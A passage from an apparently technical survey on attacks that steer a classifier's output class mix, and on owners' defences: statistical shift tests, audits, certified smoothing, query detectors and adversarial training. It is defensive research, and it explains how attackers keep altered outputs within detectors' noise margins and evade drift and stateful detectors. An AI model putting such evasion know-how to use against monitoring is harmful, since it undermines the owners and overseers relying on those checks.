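Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the cheapest strategy that meets their goal, and that this rarely involves gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deployed detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, they found cheap tricks that attackers have known for decades.

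This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained pages near the detector's class boundary, but a strong attack can push an input well past it, where the detector would be confidently wrong and wouldn't flag the input for expert review. Reviewing inputs one by one could also miss an attack that steers the overall mix of predicted classes, since each altered input may look like an ordinary mistake. The researchers acknowledge this limit, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

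In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. They conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of cost, because a method that saves queries may take much longer. An attacker in a hurry might reasonably prefer a method that uses more queries.

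Deployed systems can also withhold the feedback that many attacks require. The spam detector at Facebook that Apruzzese and colleagues describe has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate. A user who expects to see labels may therefore get little more feedback than the outsider who sees nothing. This matters more for steering a class mix than for getting a single input past the classifier, because steering requires many inputs.

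Later work mostly agrees, although much of it repeats the 2023 argument instead of testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns detectors of network intrusions, cites Apruzzese's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. The paper calls blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks. It is not a neutral source on this point, because it proposes doing without resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks. Its argument also depends on features of network traffic that photographs lack, such as strict limits on which values can change together.

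Lists of real incidents also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, which shows that the attack is possible but not that anyone would want to use it. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) says that people generally assume real incidents involving vision systems have benign causes, and that ordinary security flaws seem more common in practice.

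Some attacks may go unreported because people running classifiers don't know what to look for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of machine-learning practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about, including evasion and poisoning. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks concerns evasion. For steering, theft is a sensible worry because it gives the thief the cheapest and most precise attack compared here.

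## Noticing that the outputs have been steered

The class mix is the easiest thing for an owner to monitor, because monitoring it needs no labelled data and no change to the classifier. The owner checks whether the class proportions in recent predictions clearly differ from those in a period they trust. This will catch a careless attacker, because ordinary attacks change the mix, as Vadillo and colleagues found in their speech tests. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that, in classifiers that adjust themselves to incoming data, attacks designed only to produce the wrong label left pronounced spikes in the label distribution. An attacker who plans the mix in advance is much harder to catch this way.

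### Comparing recent predictions with a reference

A two-sample test measures how likely it is that chance alone would make two samples differ as much as they do. For predicted labels, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use Pearson's chi-squared test. The owner counts the labels of each class in both samples, works out the counts to expect if both had the same mix, and calculates

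X² = the sum, over both samples and all classes, of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose the reference contains 500 predictions of A, 300 of B and 200 of C, and the latest 1,000 predictions contain 450 of A, 300 of B and 250 of C. The expected counts are 475, 300 and 225 in each sample, so X² is 8.2. With three classes, X² exceeds 6.0 by chance only 5% of the time, so the owner should investigate. With the same proportions but only 500 predictions per sample, X² would be 4.1, which is below that threshold.

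An owner who also stores the class scores can compare those too. Rabanser and colleagues did this one class at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To limit false alarms, they divided the 5% threshold by the number of classes, which gives about 0.4% for twelve classes. Scores might reveal an attack that doesn't change the class totals. DeepFool, for instance, stops as soon as the target class scores highest, so its altered inputs should produce unusually many near-ties between the top two classes. An attacker can avoid this by continuing until the target class leads by a normal margin.

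Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on a trained classifier's outputs detected shifts best in experiments on two sets of small images. But they don't offer the approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different inputs lead to the same output, so it is easy to construct a change in the inputs that leaves the outputs unchanged. They guess that such changes are very rare when nobody is trying to cause them, but steering that preserves the class mix causes one deliberately.

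An owner who tests every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, instead treat the predictions as a continuous stream and look for the point where the class frequencies changed.

### How large a shift can stay hidden

If a class normally has a share p of the outputs, and the owner knows this share exactly, then 95% of samples of n independent predictions will give a share within

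1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

of p. An attacker who stays inside this range looks like ordinary variation. For a class with a share of 20%, the range is:

| Predictions in the test | Shift that can hide | Labels this represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 78 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 points | about 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 points | about 780 |

A shift at the limit of 2.5 points over 1,000 predictions sets off the alarm about half the time. The shift must reach 3.5 points for the owner to have an 80% chance of noticing it. The range also widens to 3.5 points if the reference is itself a sample of only 1,000.

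In a larger sample, an attacker can hide more changed labels, but they make up a smaller percentage of the total. Pooling batches therefore still helps the owner a lot. Someone who changes 25 labels in every batch of 1,000 may pass each test separately, but after 100 batches they have changed 2,500 labels, ten times as many as could go unnoticed in a pooled test.

In practice, natural variation in the class mix often limits detection. Rabanser and colleagues point out that real distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. If the share of angry customer posts rises and falls by 2 percentage points from week to week, the classifier's owner has to tolerate changes of that size however many posts there are. In 100,000 posts, an attacker could then alter 2,000 labels without being noticed, instead of about 250.

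If the owner compares each day only with the day before, an attacker could move a class by 0.2 points a day without causing a noticeable jump, and the shift would reach 6 points after a month. A fixed reference from a trusted period prevents this, although the owner will eventually have to update it for legitimate reasons.

Totals that are too steady can also be a sign of steering. An attacker who sees the results and fills an exact quota removes the normal random variation. In batches of 1,000, a class with a 20% share should vary by about 1.3 percentage points, so a month of batches at almost exactly 20% would be very unlikely by chance. This check takes little effort, but an attacker who thinks of it can easily add some variation back.

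### Estimating the true class frequencies

When the class mix does change, the owner will want to know whether the inputs have really changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduced black-box shift estimation for this. It starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to inputs of each true class, which the owner measures on labelled data. If C is this matrix, with one column for each true class, then

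predicted mix = C × true mix, so true mix = C⁻¹ × predicted mix

The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes the formula becomes

true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (h − f)

where h is the fraction of the class that the classifier labels correctly and f is the fraction of other inputs that it wrongly puts in the class. A better classifier gives a more precise answer. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.05, an error of 1 point in the reported share becomes 1.2 points in the estimate, but if h is 0.6 and f is 0.4, it becomes 5 points.

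The method depends on the label-shift assumption, which is

q(x, y) = q(y) × p(x | y)

Here p describes the original data and q the recent data. The distribution of inputs within a class, p(x | y), is assumed to be the same in both. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the disease may look the same. An adversarial attack breaks this assumption because it changes the inputs within a class, so the confusion matrix measured on clean data is then wrong.

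Suppose 30% of the posts a company's customers write are angry. Its classifier labels 90% of angry posts and 5% of the others as angry, so the reported share is 30.5%. An attacker alters enough angry posts to halve the reported share to 15.25%. The formula then gives (0.1525 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 12%, although the true share is still 30%. The company would get the same result if its customers had really calmed down.

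Lipton and colleagues also use the estimated frequencies to correct the classifier, which is sensible after a real shift but can make things worse after an attack. The correction has the same effect here as in the earlier chest-scan example. It lowers the prior for anger from 30% to 12%, so unaltered posts whose probability of anger was between 50% and about 76% lose the label.

If the attacker keeps the original mix, the estimate returns the normal frequencies, however many labels are wrong. The attacker can also use this to hide a real change. Suppose a service failure raises the true share of angry posts from 30% to 45%. If the attacker moves a third of the angry posts to other labels, the reported share stays at about 30%, and the owner can't tell from either the test or the estimate that customers are angrier.

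Other estimators have the same weakness. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, favour a method that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its confusion matrix. It corrects those probabilities for systematic over- or underconfidence, then looks for the class frequencies that best fit them. It also assumes that inputs within a class haven't changed. If an attack makes the classifier give an angry post a low probability of anger, the method counts the post as evidence that anger is rare.

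The inversion sometimes exposes an attack by returning an impossible result. In the example, the classifier's ordinary mistakes should produce a reported share of 5% even on a day with no angry posts. A reported share of 3% gives an estimate of −2.4%, and if the sample is large enough to rule out chance, something other than label shift must have happened. The attacker avoids this by keeping the reported share above 5%.

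### The tweet-emotion experiment

Vadillo and colleagues (2023) attacked the tweet-emotion classifier with a genetic algorithm that changes words and needs only query access. As in the speech tests, they computed attacks towards every class in advance and discarded those over a chosen limit, here on the number of queries or the edit distance.

Next, they chose a source mix, set some tweets aside for planning and drew 1,000 random target mixes. For each target mix, they computed the transition matrix with EWTM, the most accurate planning method in their speech tests, and ran the attack on the remaining tweets. They applied the label-shift test to growing batches, each containing all the tweets from the one before. At each size, they recorded whether the outputs differed significantly from the source mix and how close the outputs were to the target mix.

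According to the paper's abstract, the attack can evade label-shift detection, but the abstract doesn't give a rate. The rate would depend heavily on batch size and how far apart the two mixes are. To illustrate, suppose anger normally has a 30% share and the owner knows this exactly. The next table gives the number of posts at which the test has about an even chance of detecting a lower share.

| Reported share of anger | Posts needed |
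|---|---|
| 29.5% | about 32,300 |
| 28% | about 2,000 |
| 25% | about 320 |
| 15% | about 36 |

An attacker who halves the reported share can therefore stay hidden for only a few dozen posts, if the owner has a trusted reference and the posts are independent. An attacker who shifts the share by only half a point can stay hidden for three days at 10,000 posts a day. The experiment's use of growing batches is a good design because almost any attack would look stealthy in a test on one small batch.

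The edit-distance limit doesn't guarantee that a tweet keeps its meaning. Replacing "angry" with "upset" in a 100-character tweet changes five characters, but so can inserting a word that reverses the meaning. If the edit changes the emotion, the classifier's new label may be correct for the altered text, though the company still gets a false picture of its customers. The attacker's queries could also reveal the attack, since searching involves sending many nearly identical tweets.

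### What a small labelled audit adds

None of these checks compares the predictions with the truth. An owner can do this by choosing some recent inputs at random and labelling them by hand. If the attack makes a fraction φ of all inputs wrong, regardless of whether the classifier would have got them right, the accuracy in the audit should be

clean accuracy × (1 − φ)

Suppose clean accuracy is 95% and an attacker mislabels 40% of the inputs while preserving the class mix. The chi-squared test does not detect the attack, but accuracy drops to 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. In an audit of 50 inputs, the owner expects two or three mistakes normally and about 21 under this attack. If the owner investigates after finding seven or more mistakes, about 1.2% of audits without an attack raise a false alarm, and the chance of missing the attack is around two in a million.

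Detecting smaller attacks requires much larger audits. The next table gives the approximate number of inputs an audit needs for an 80% chance of detection, with false alarms in at most 5% of audits.

| Inputs mislabelled by the attack | Accuracy in the audit | Inputs to label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 6 |
| 10% | 85.5% | about 55 |
| 5% | 90.3% | about 170 |
| 1% | 94.1% | about 3,500 |

The size of the stream doesn't affect these numbers, so an audit of 50 inputs is as informative about a million predictions as about 10,000. An audit is best at catching the attack in which most labels are wrong but the totals look normal, which is the one that monitoring the class mix is worst at catching.

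A random sample is less useful when the harm falls on a rare class. In the earlier production-line example, 5 of every 100 parts are faulty, and an attacker swaps their labels with those of 5 sound parts. A random audit of 50 parts contains only two or three that the classifier labelled faulty. If the owner instead audits ten parts with that label, all ten are sound. It therefore makes sense to audit some items from every predicted class, especially the rare ones.

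Auditing by predicted class also repairs the frequency estimate. In the anger example, about 77% of the posts still labelled as angry really are angry, as are about 21.5% of the posts with other labels. Combining these with the reported shares gives

0.1525 × 0.77 + 0.8475 × 0.215 = 0.30

which is the true share. This works under attack because the owner measures the classifier's mistakes on the inputs that are arriving now, rather than on clean ones. The answer is only as precise as the audit. Even 50 posts with other labels would include about 11 angry ones, compared with about two before the attack, which is enough to show that the 12% estimate is wrong but not enough to give the exact share.

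To choose what to label, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the owner train a second classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, then hand-label the inputs it most confidently identifies as recent. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This could save a lot of labelling when altered inputs look unusual, but an attacker who makes them look normal can keep them out of the sample. At least part of the audit should therefore be random, and the attacker shouldn't be able to predict which inputs it will include.

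A fall in accuracy doesn't prove an attack, since new slang or a different microphone could also cause one. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers tests that measure several kinds of shift on a comparable scale, and describes them as especially valuable when labelled recent data are scarce. An owner could use them to check whether some classes have become more common or the inputs within them have changed. The people labelling the audit also need to see the input exactly as the classifier received it. But if an altered tweet really has a different meaning, they will agree with the classifier, and only a comparison with the original would reveal the change.

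### When the attacker prepares for the detector

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) warns that detectors which seem to work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. It recommends testing a detector against both a standard attack and one designed to evade it.

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors that compare a network's internal activity on a set of inputs with its activity on natural inputs. The detectors choose natural inputs with the same mix of predicted labels, so controlling the class mix doesn't help the attacker. One detector caught three standard attacks every time from sets of 30 to 50 altered images. When Kaya and colleagues crafted the altered images jointly to match natural statistics, 97% still got their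 target label, and the same detector caught fewer than 1% of sets of 100. Detectors needed more than 1,000 of these images to perform acceptably.

These results assume an attacker with full access to the model. Kaya and colleagues describe the attack as only moderately successful when they prepared it on a substitute model. But the tests also favoured the detectors, because every image in a suspicious set was adversarial. If only 15% of a stream is adversarial, the difference between the averages is 15% as large, and a detector needs roughly 44 times as many inputs. By that estimate, even a standard attack that a detector catches from 30 images would take about 1,300. None of this affects a random audit, because the labels are still wrong.

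An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a drift detector working alongside it. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the malware as harmless and the detector did not rank it among the 500 samples most in need of human inspection. With one detector, larger changes to the malware eventually made the attack less successful, because the altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training data. With another detector, which measures distance from a class boundary, larger changes could help, because a program far from all known examples can also be far from the boundary and so look like a secure member of its class.

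For someone steering a class mix, the first result means that a generous distortion limit can backfire, because it makes more classes reachable but may also make the altered inputs stand out. The second result is a reason not to assume that every detector will have this effect, so an owner has to test the particular combination of classifier and detector.

A change can also escape detection because of its timing. Most drift detectors compare the data in two windows of time. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) show that a change can escape these detectors exactly when its effects average out to the same value in both windows of every pair compared. For example, an owner who looks only at daily totals will miss a change that reverses itself within each day.

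Hinder and colleagues confirmed this with streams of 1,000 artificial data points. A detector with a fixed reference of 100 points missed one repeating pattern. In 80% of the runs, the smallest p-value in the stream, which measures how easily chance could explain the difference, was between 0.28 and 0.63. When they lengthened the reference to 150 points, the p-value fell to 0.00. Other patterns were missed with the longer reference but detected with the shorter one. Using several detectors with different windows therefore helps, because all of them would have to miss a change for it to go unnoticed. The researchers also show that detectors which look for any change within a single window aren't vulnerable to this kind of attack, and note that the hidden patterns may be numerically unstable.

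The same blind spots can help by filtering out regular cycles. In pressure data from a water network, one-day windows flagged every weekend, while one-week windows were unaffected by the weekly cycle and mainly flagged a leak. An owner whose customers complain more on Mondays could also use one-week windows, adding shorter ones in case an attacker's changes follow the same cycle.

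## Matching the defence to the attacker

Monitoring and audits can show an owner that someone is steering a classifier, but they don't make its output on any input harder to change. Most defences that make this harder work against only one kind of access. For example, a detector that looks for repeated queries can't detect an attacker who has copied the weights and can test every change in private.

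### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the owner runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on each batch of training inputs, then updates the weights so that the classifier gives the altered inputs their correct labels. With a ten-step attack, this takes about eleven times as much gradient computation as ordinary training. The trained classifier runs at its normal speed.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use the model's weights. The table gives the results, in percent, for the most robust model in each kind of test.

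| Images and limit | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

These were the best results on the leaderboard in July 2026, although its newest model dates from 2024. They come from attackers with full access, who gain no further advantage from knowing about the defence. An attacker who allows larger changes, or measures them in a different norm, could still do much better.

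The main drawback is the loss of clean accuracy, which occurs whether or not anyone attacks. Part of the gap in the table comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared models only with ordinary versions of the same architecture, the average loss was between 4 and 14 percentage points, with the largest loss on CIFAR-100.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. With randomised smoothing, which does give a guarantee, the owner adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the output when one label has a large majority.

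If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top label wins on at least a fraction q of all possible noisy copies (with q above one half), no change with an ℓ2 length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.64, and a 99% majority gives 1.16.

The owner has to estimate q from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and a permitted error of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote only establishes that q is at least 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results for handwritten digits that drop suddenly to zero, which this limit would explain. The table gives the percentage of digits that plain smoothing labels correctly and certifies out to each radius.

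| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6 | 85.6 | 69.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 23.8 | 0 |

Better training can help a lot within the limit. With σ = 0.25, SmoothMix training certified 96.9% of digits at a radius of 0.75, but it too certified none at 1.0.

Ordinary classifiers handle noisy inputs badly, so the owner normally has to train one to handle them. Diffusion-denoised smoothing avoids this training. The owner adds noise to the input, removes most of it with a ready-made diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier (*Beyond Classification*, 2025). *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applied variants of this method to an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy. Extra denoising steps consistently lowered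 clean accuracy because each one introduced more randomness. Voting over five denoised versions raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further.

Certification is slow because 10,000 inputs, with 10,000 copies of each, take 100 million passes through the classifier, or about 28 hours at 1,000 passes a second. An owner could certify only a sample of inputs and use fewer copies for everyday labels, though using fewer copies adds a small chance that the vote comes out differently.

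The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the weights and the method, but only within the stated radius and norm. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 4 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers only about two-thirds of a level per value, so it guarantees little against the ℓ∞ attacks in the previous table.

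### What a certificate means for the class mix

Let pᵢ be the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels i, and let cᵢ be the fraction of those inputs whose label is certified at the attacker's distortion limit. An input with a certified label can't move to another class. In the worst case, all the others move to class j, so the share of class j can't exceed

pⱼ + the sum of pᵢ(1 − cᵢ) over all other classes i

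With the usual clean mix of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and 70% of labels certified in every class, the limit for C is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44. No attack within the radius, known or new, can therefore reach the target share of 50%. The owner could rule out that target by certifying slightly more than 62.5% of labels.

Certificates also limit how far a class can shrink, because at least pᵢcᵢ of all outputs must stay in class i. A can't fall below 35%, so its target of 20% is also impossible. The fooling rate can't exceed the uncertified share of all inputs, here 30%. If the attacker controls only a random quarter of the inputs, C can gain at most a quarter as much, and its limit becomes 26%.

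The owner has to estimate cᵢ from a sample. With 500 inputs from each class, the limit of 44% has a typical error of about 1.2 points, so a cautious owner might use 46%.

For the handwritten digits, if the ten classes are equally common and equally well certified, smoothing with σ = 0.25 limits any class to about 38% of the outputs at a radius of 0.75. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 lowers the limit to about 26%. At a radius of 1.0, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing, so its limit is 100%, while the limit with σ = 0.5 is about 36%.

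An owner can put robust accuracy into the same formula, but the result is an estimate. On CIFAR-10, the best model in the first table classifies 75.3% of images correctly under attack, which would limit a class that starts at 10% to about 32%. The real limit is probably lower for most classes, because an attacker who can push an image into some wrong class often can't push it into the one they want. A stronger attack could raise the limit.

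Even by this estimate, adversarial training may rule out an extreme target mix but leave a moderate one achievable. Raising a class from 10% to 20% of outputs requires moving only 11% of the other inputs into it, and the attacks make the best model wrong on about 25% of inputs.

### Raising the price of queries

Returning labels without scores makes an attack take more queries but, as shown earlier, doesn't prevent it. It also leaves honest customers without information about how confident the classifier is. Rate limits have a more predictable effect. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, somebody with 100 accounts would need 12 weeks for the 8.4 million queries that GuidedRay takes to alter 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. The limit achieves little if new accounts are free.

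Adding a little random noise to every input makes small changes in the scores harder to measure. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against Square, an attack that searches at random for better scores. After 1,000 queries per image, an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 0.2%. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, accuracy under the same attack was 66.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.2%. An attacker who knows about the noise can send each input several times and average the scores, so over a longer search this defence may mainly multiply the number of queries the attack needs.

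### Detectors that remember earlier queries

A query search sends many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary customers rarely do. An early detector compared each query only with others from the same account, so attackers could avoid it by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) compares queries across all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes called hashes from many segments of the image, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. It rejects any new query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one.

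In its developers' tests, Blacklight often detected an attack after a handful of queries. The developers also simulated attackers who were given the exact gradient at every query. Blacklight detected 100% of those imitating the Carlini–Wagner attack and 81% of those imitating projected gradient descent. The system deletes its stored fingerprints about once a day. The developers estimate that an attacker who waited for each deletion would need about three years to finish even the fastest successful attack.

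These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such detectors, including Blacklight. Its best attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against all four, with a practical number of queries.

Stricter thresholds catch more attacks but also flag more honest customers, such as someone sending consecutive frames from a fixed camera. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these systems. They point out that designers usually choose the thresholds by hand, without knowing the formal limits.

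A newer design, from *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), adds a second check. It first collects similar queries with a randomised comparison, then tests whether the original label's score follows a pattern over time. Each query in an attack depends on earlier results, so the score tends to drift, whereas in camera footage it should vary without a trend. The table gives the paper's averages over five attacks.

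| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Harmless queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Harmless queries flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 91% | 31% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from camera footage, which made up a large part of the harmless queries, so its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. The new detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It needed about 25 megabytes of memory and 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query.

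The evidence against adaptive attackers is much weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two adapted attacks on 20 images from each dataset, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. With so few images, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Against Blacklight, the same attacks failed completely on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on only 35% and 55% of ImageNet images, although Feng and colleagues had reached almost 100% on several datasets. The attacks used in the test were therefore probably weaker than the best available ones.

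These detectors have one advantage against steering, which is that an attacker who wants to alter 1,000 inputs has to run about 1,000 searches, and the owner needs to catch only one to discover the attack. If each search had an independent 1% chance of detection, the chance that all 1,000 would go undetected would be about 0.004%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a method that evades the detector once will probably do so again.

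A detector that reacts after 20 queries can still miss a transfer attack, which needs only one query per input. An owner who blocks long searches should therefore expect attackers to switch to substitute models.

### Training against attacks from public models

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for this combination. They assume the owner keeps the weights secret and stops query attacks by other means, so the attacker has to compute changes on a public model. The owner prepares such attacks on three or four public models, then trains one classifier to label the altered inputs correctly.

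The 264 attacks used to test PubDef each combine one of 24 public models with one of 11 attack algorithms. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most successful of these attacks, both in percent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0 | 81.5 / 0 | 80.4 / 0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| DVERGE ensemble | 87.6 / 59.6 | 6.3 / 2.1 | – |
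| TRS ensemble | 86.9 / 66.7 | 63.9 / 39.1 | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef had the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets and lost only 0.2 to 5.3 points of clean accuracy. Training it for 50 passes through the data takes about half as long as adversarial training, because the owner prepares the attacks only once. PubDef also protected against attacks it had not trained on, with a loss of at most 7.6 points. In these results, any wrong label counts as a successful attack, so a transfer attacker who needs one particular label would probably do worse.

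The protection depends on keeping PubDef's weights secret, though, because an attacker who has them can reduce its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues also warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute model, perhaps using the real classifier to label the data. PubDef alone is weak against score-based queries, with 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries. Adding the same input noise as before raises this to 79.8% but lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points.

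### Ensembles and unusual models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, so an attacker has to push an input across the boundaries of enough of them to change the result. An ensemble helps little if its members share weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes two aims of ensemble training: to make the members' outputs more varied and to stop attacks from carrying over between them. DVERGE does this by separating out the fragile features each member relies on, and TRS by making the members' gradients point in different directions.

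In the PubDef tests, both ensembles, when combined with adversarial training, did worse than a single adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, but TRS did better on CIFAR-100. Each extra ensemble member adds computation for every input.

An owner can instead keep a single classifier that differs from the public ones. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. It proves that, for linear models, how well an attack transfers from one model to another depends directly on how similar the two are. In its experiments, as the attack on one model became stronger, the model that performed best on the altered data was increasingly different from the attacked one.

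A different architecture may not be enough if the training labels come from a common source. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many altered versions of a handwritten digit an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of classifiers. Groups with varied architectures and training required more versions than groups whose classifiers differed only in their random starting weights.

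They then trained 20 varied classifiers further on labels from one shared teacher model. Fooling 85% of the group took substantially fewer versions after this training, although each classifier remained about as hard to attack individually. An owner who saves money by training on a public model's labels may therefore make attacks transfer more easily without seeing any change in ordinary robustness tests. These were small classifiers for an easy task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

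### Finding a repeated pattern

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every input it alters, so averaging those inputs can reveal the pattern. Suppose 60% of the images labelled C carry a pattern that changes each pixel by 10 levels out of 255, while natural pixel values vary by about 60 levels. In an average of 3,600 of these images, the pattern contributes 6 levels per pixel and natural variation leaves an error of about 1 level. The owner can make the pattern clearer by subtracting the average of trusted images from this average.

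Once the owner has an estimate of the pattern, they can check how strongly each new input matches it, subtract it from the inputs that match, and classify those again. If the label changes, the input was probably altered. This takes little computation and doesn't affect inputs that don't match. Averaging separately by predicted class is important because inputs with a targeted perturbation are concentrated in the class it produces.

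This calculation is simplified, because inputs from A or B also look different from genuine members of C, so the average will contain traces of their real content. An attacker who expects the check can use several patterns or a generator that varies the change. With ten unrelated patterns, each contributes only 0.6 levels to the average, and the owner needs 100 times as many images for an equally clear result. Adversarial training and smoothing don't depend on repetition, because they are designed for any change within the distortion limit, including a universal perturbation.

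### Choosing between classifiers at random

An owner with two classifiers could pick one at random for each input, so that the attacker never knows which one to fool. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, used game theory to find when this helps. In their model, the classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and the owner uses the first with probability p. The attacker studies the labels and prepares an input certain to fool one classifier. If the owner uses the other, the attack works with probability 1 − Δ.

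An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and one on the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks the better option, so the owner should make the two probabilities equal by setting p to one half, even if one classifier is less accurate than the other. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

Randomising between the two classifiers helps little when both are accurate. If each is 95% accurate, they can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, and randomising lowers the attacker's success only from 100% to 95%. Vorobeychik and Li point out that better classifiers therefore leave the owner worse off after such an attack, though they don't recommend using inaccurate ones.

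For indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad range of inputs, they found that the owner should usually use the more accurate classifier. An attacker steering the mix of output classes affects many inputs but prepares each one carefully, so both results are relevant. In their paper, "targeted" means aimed at one hand-picked input, and the model has only two labels, so the model doesn't cover attacks that choose among many classes.

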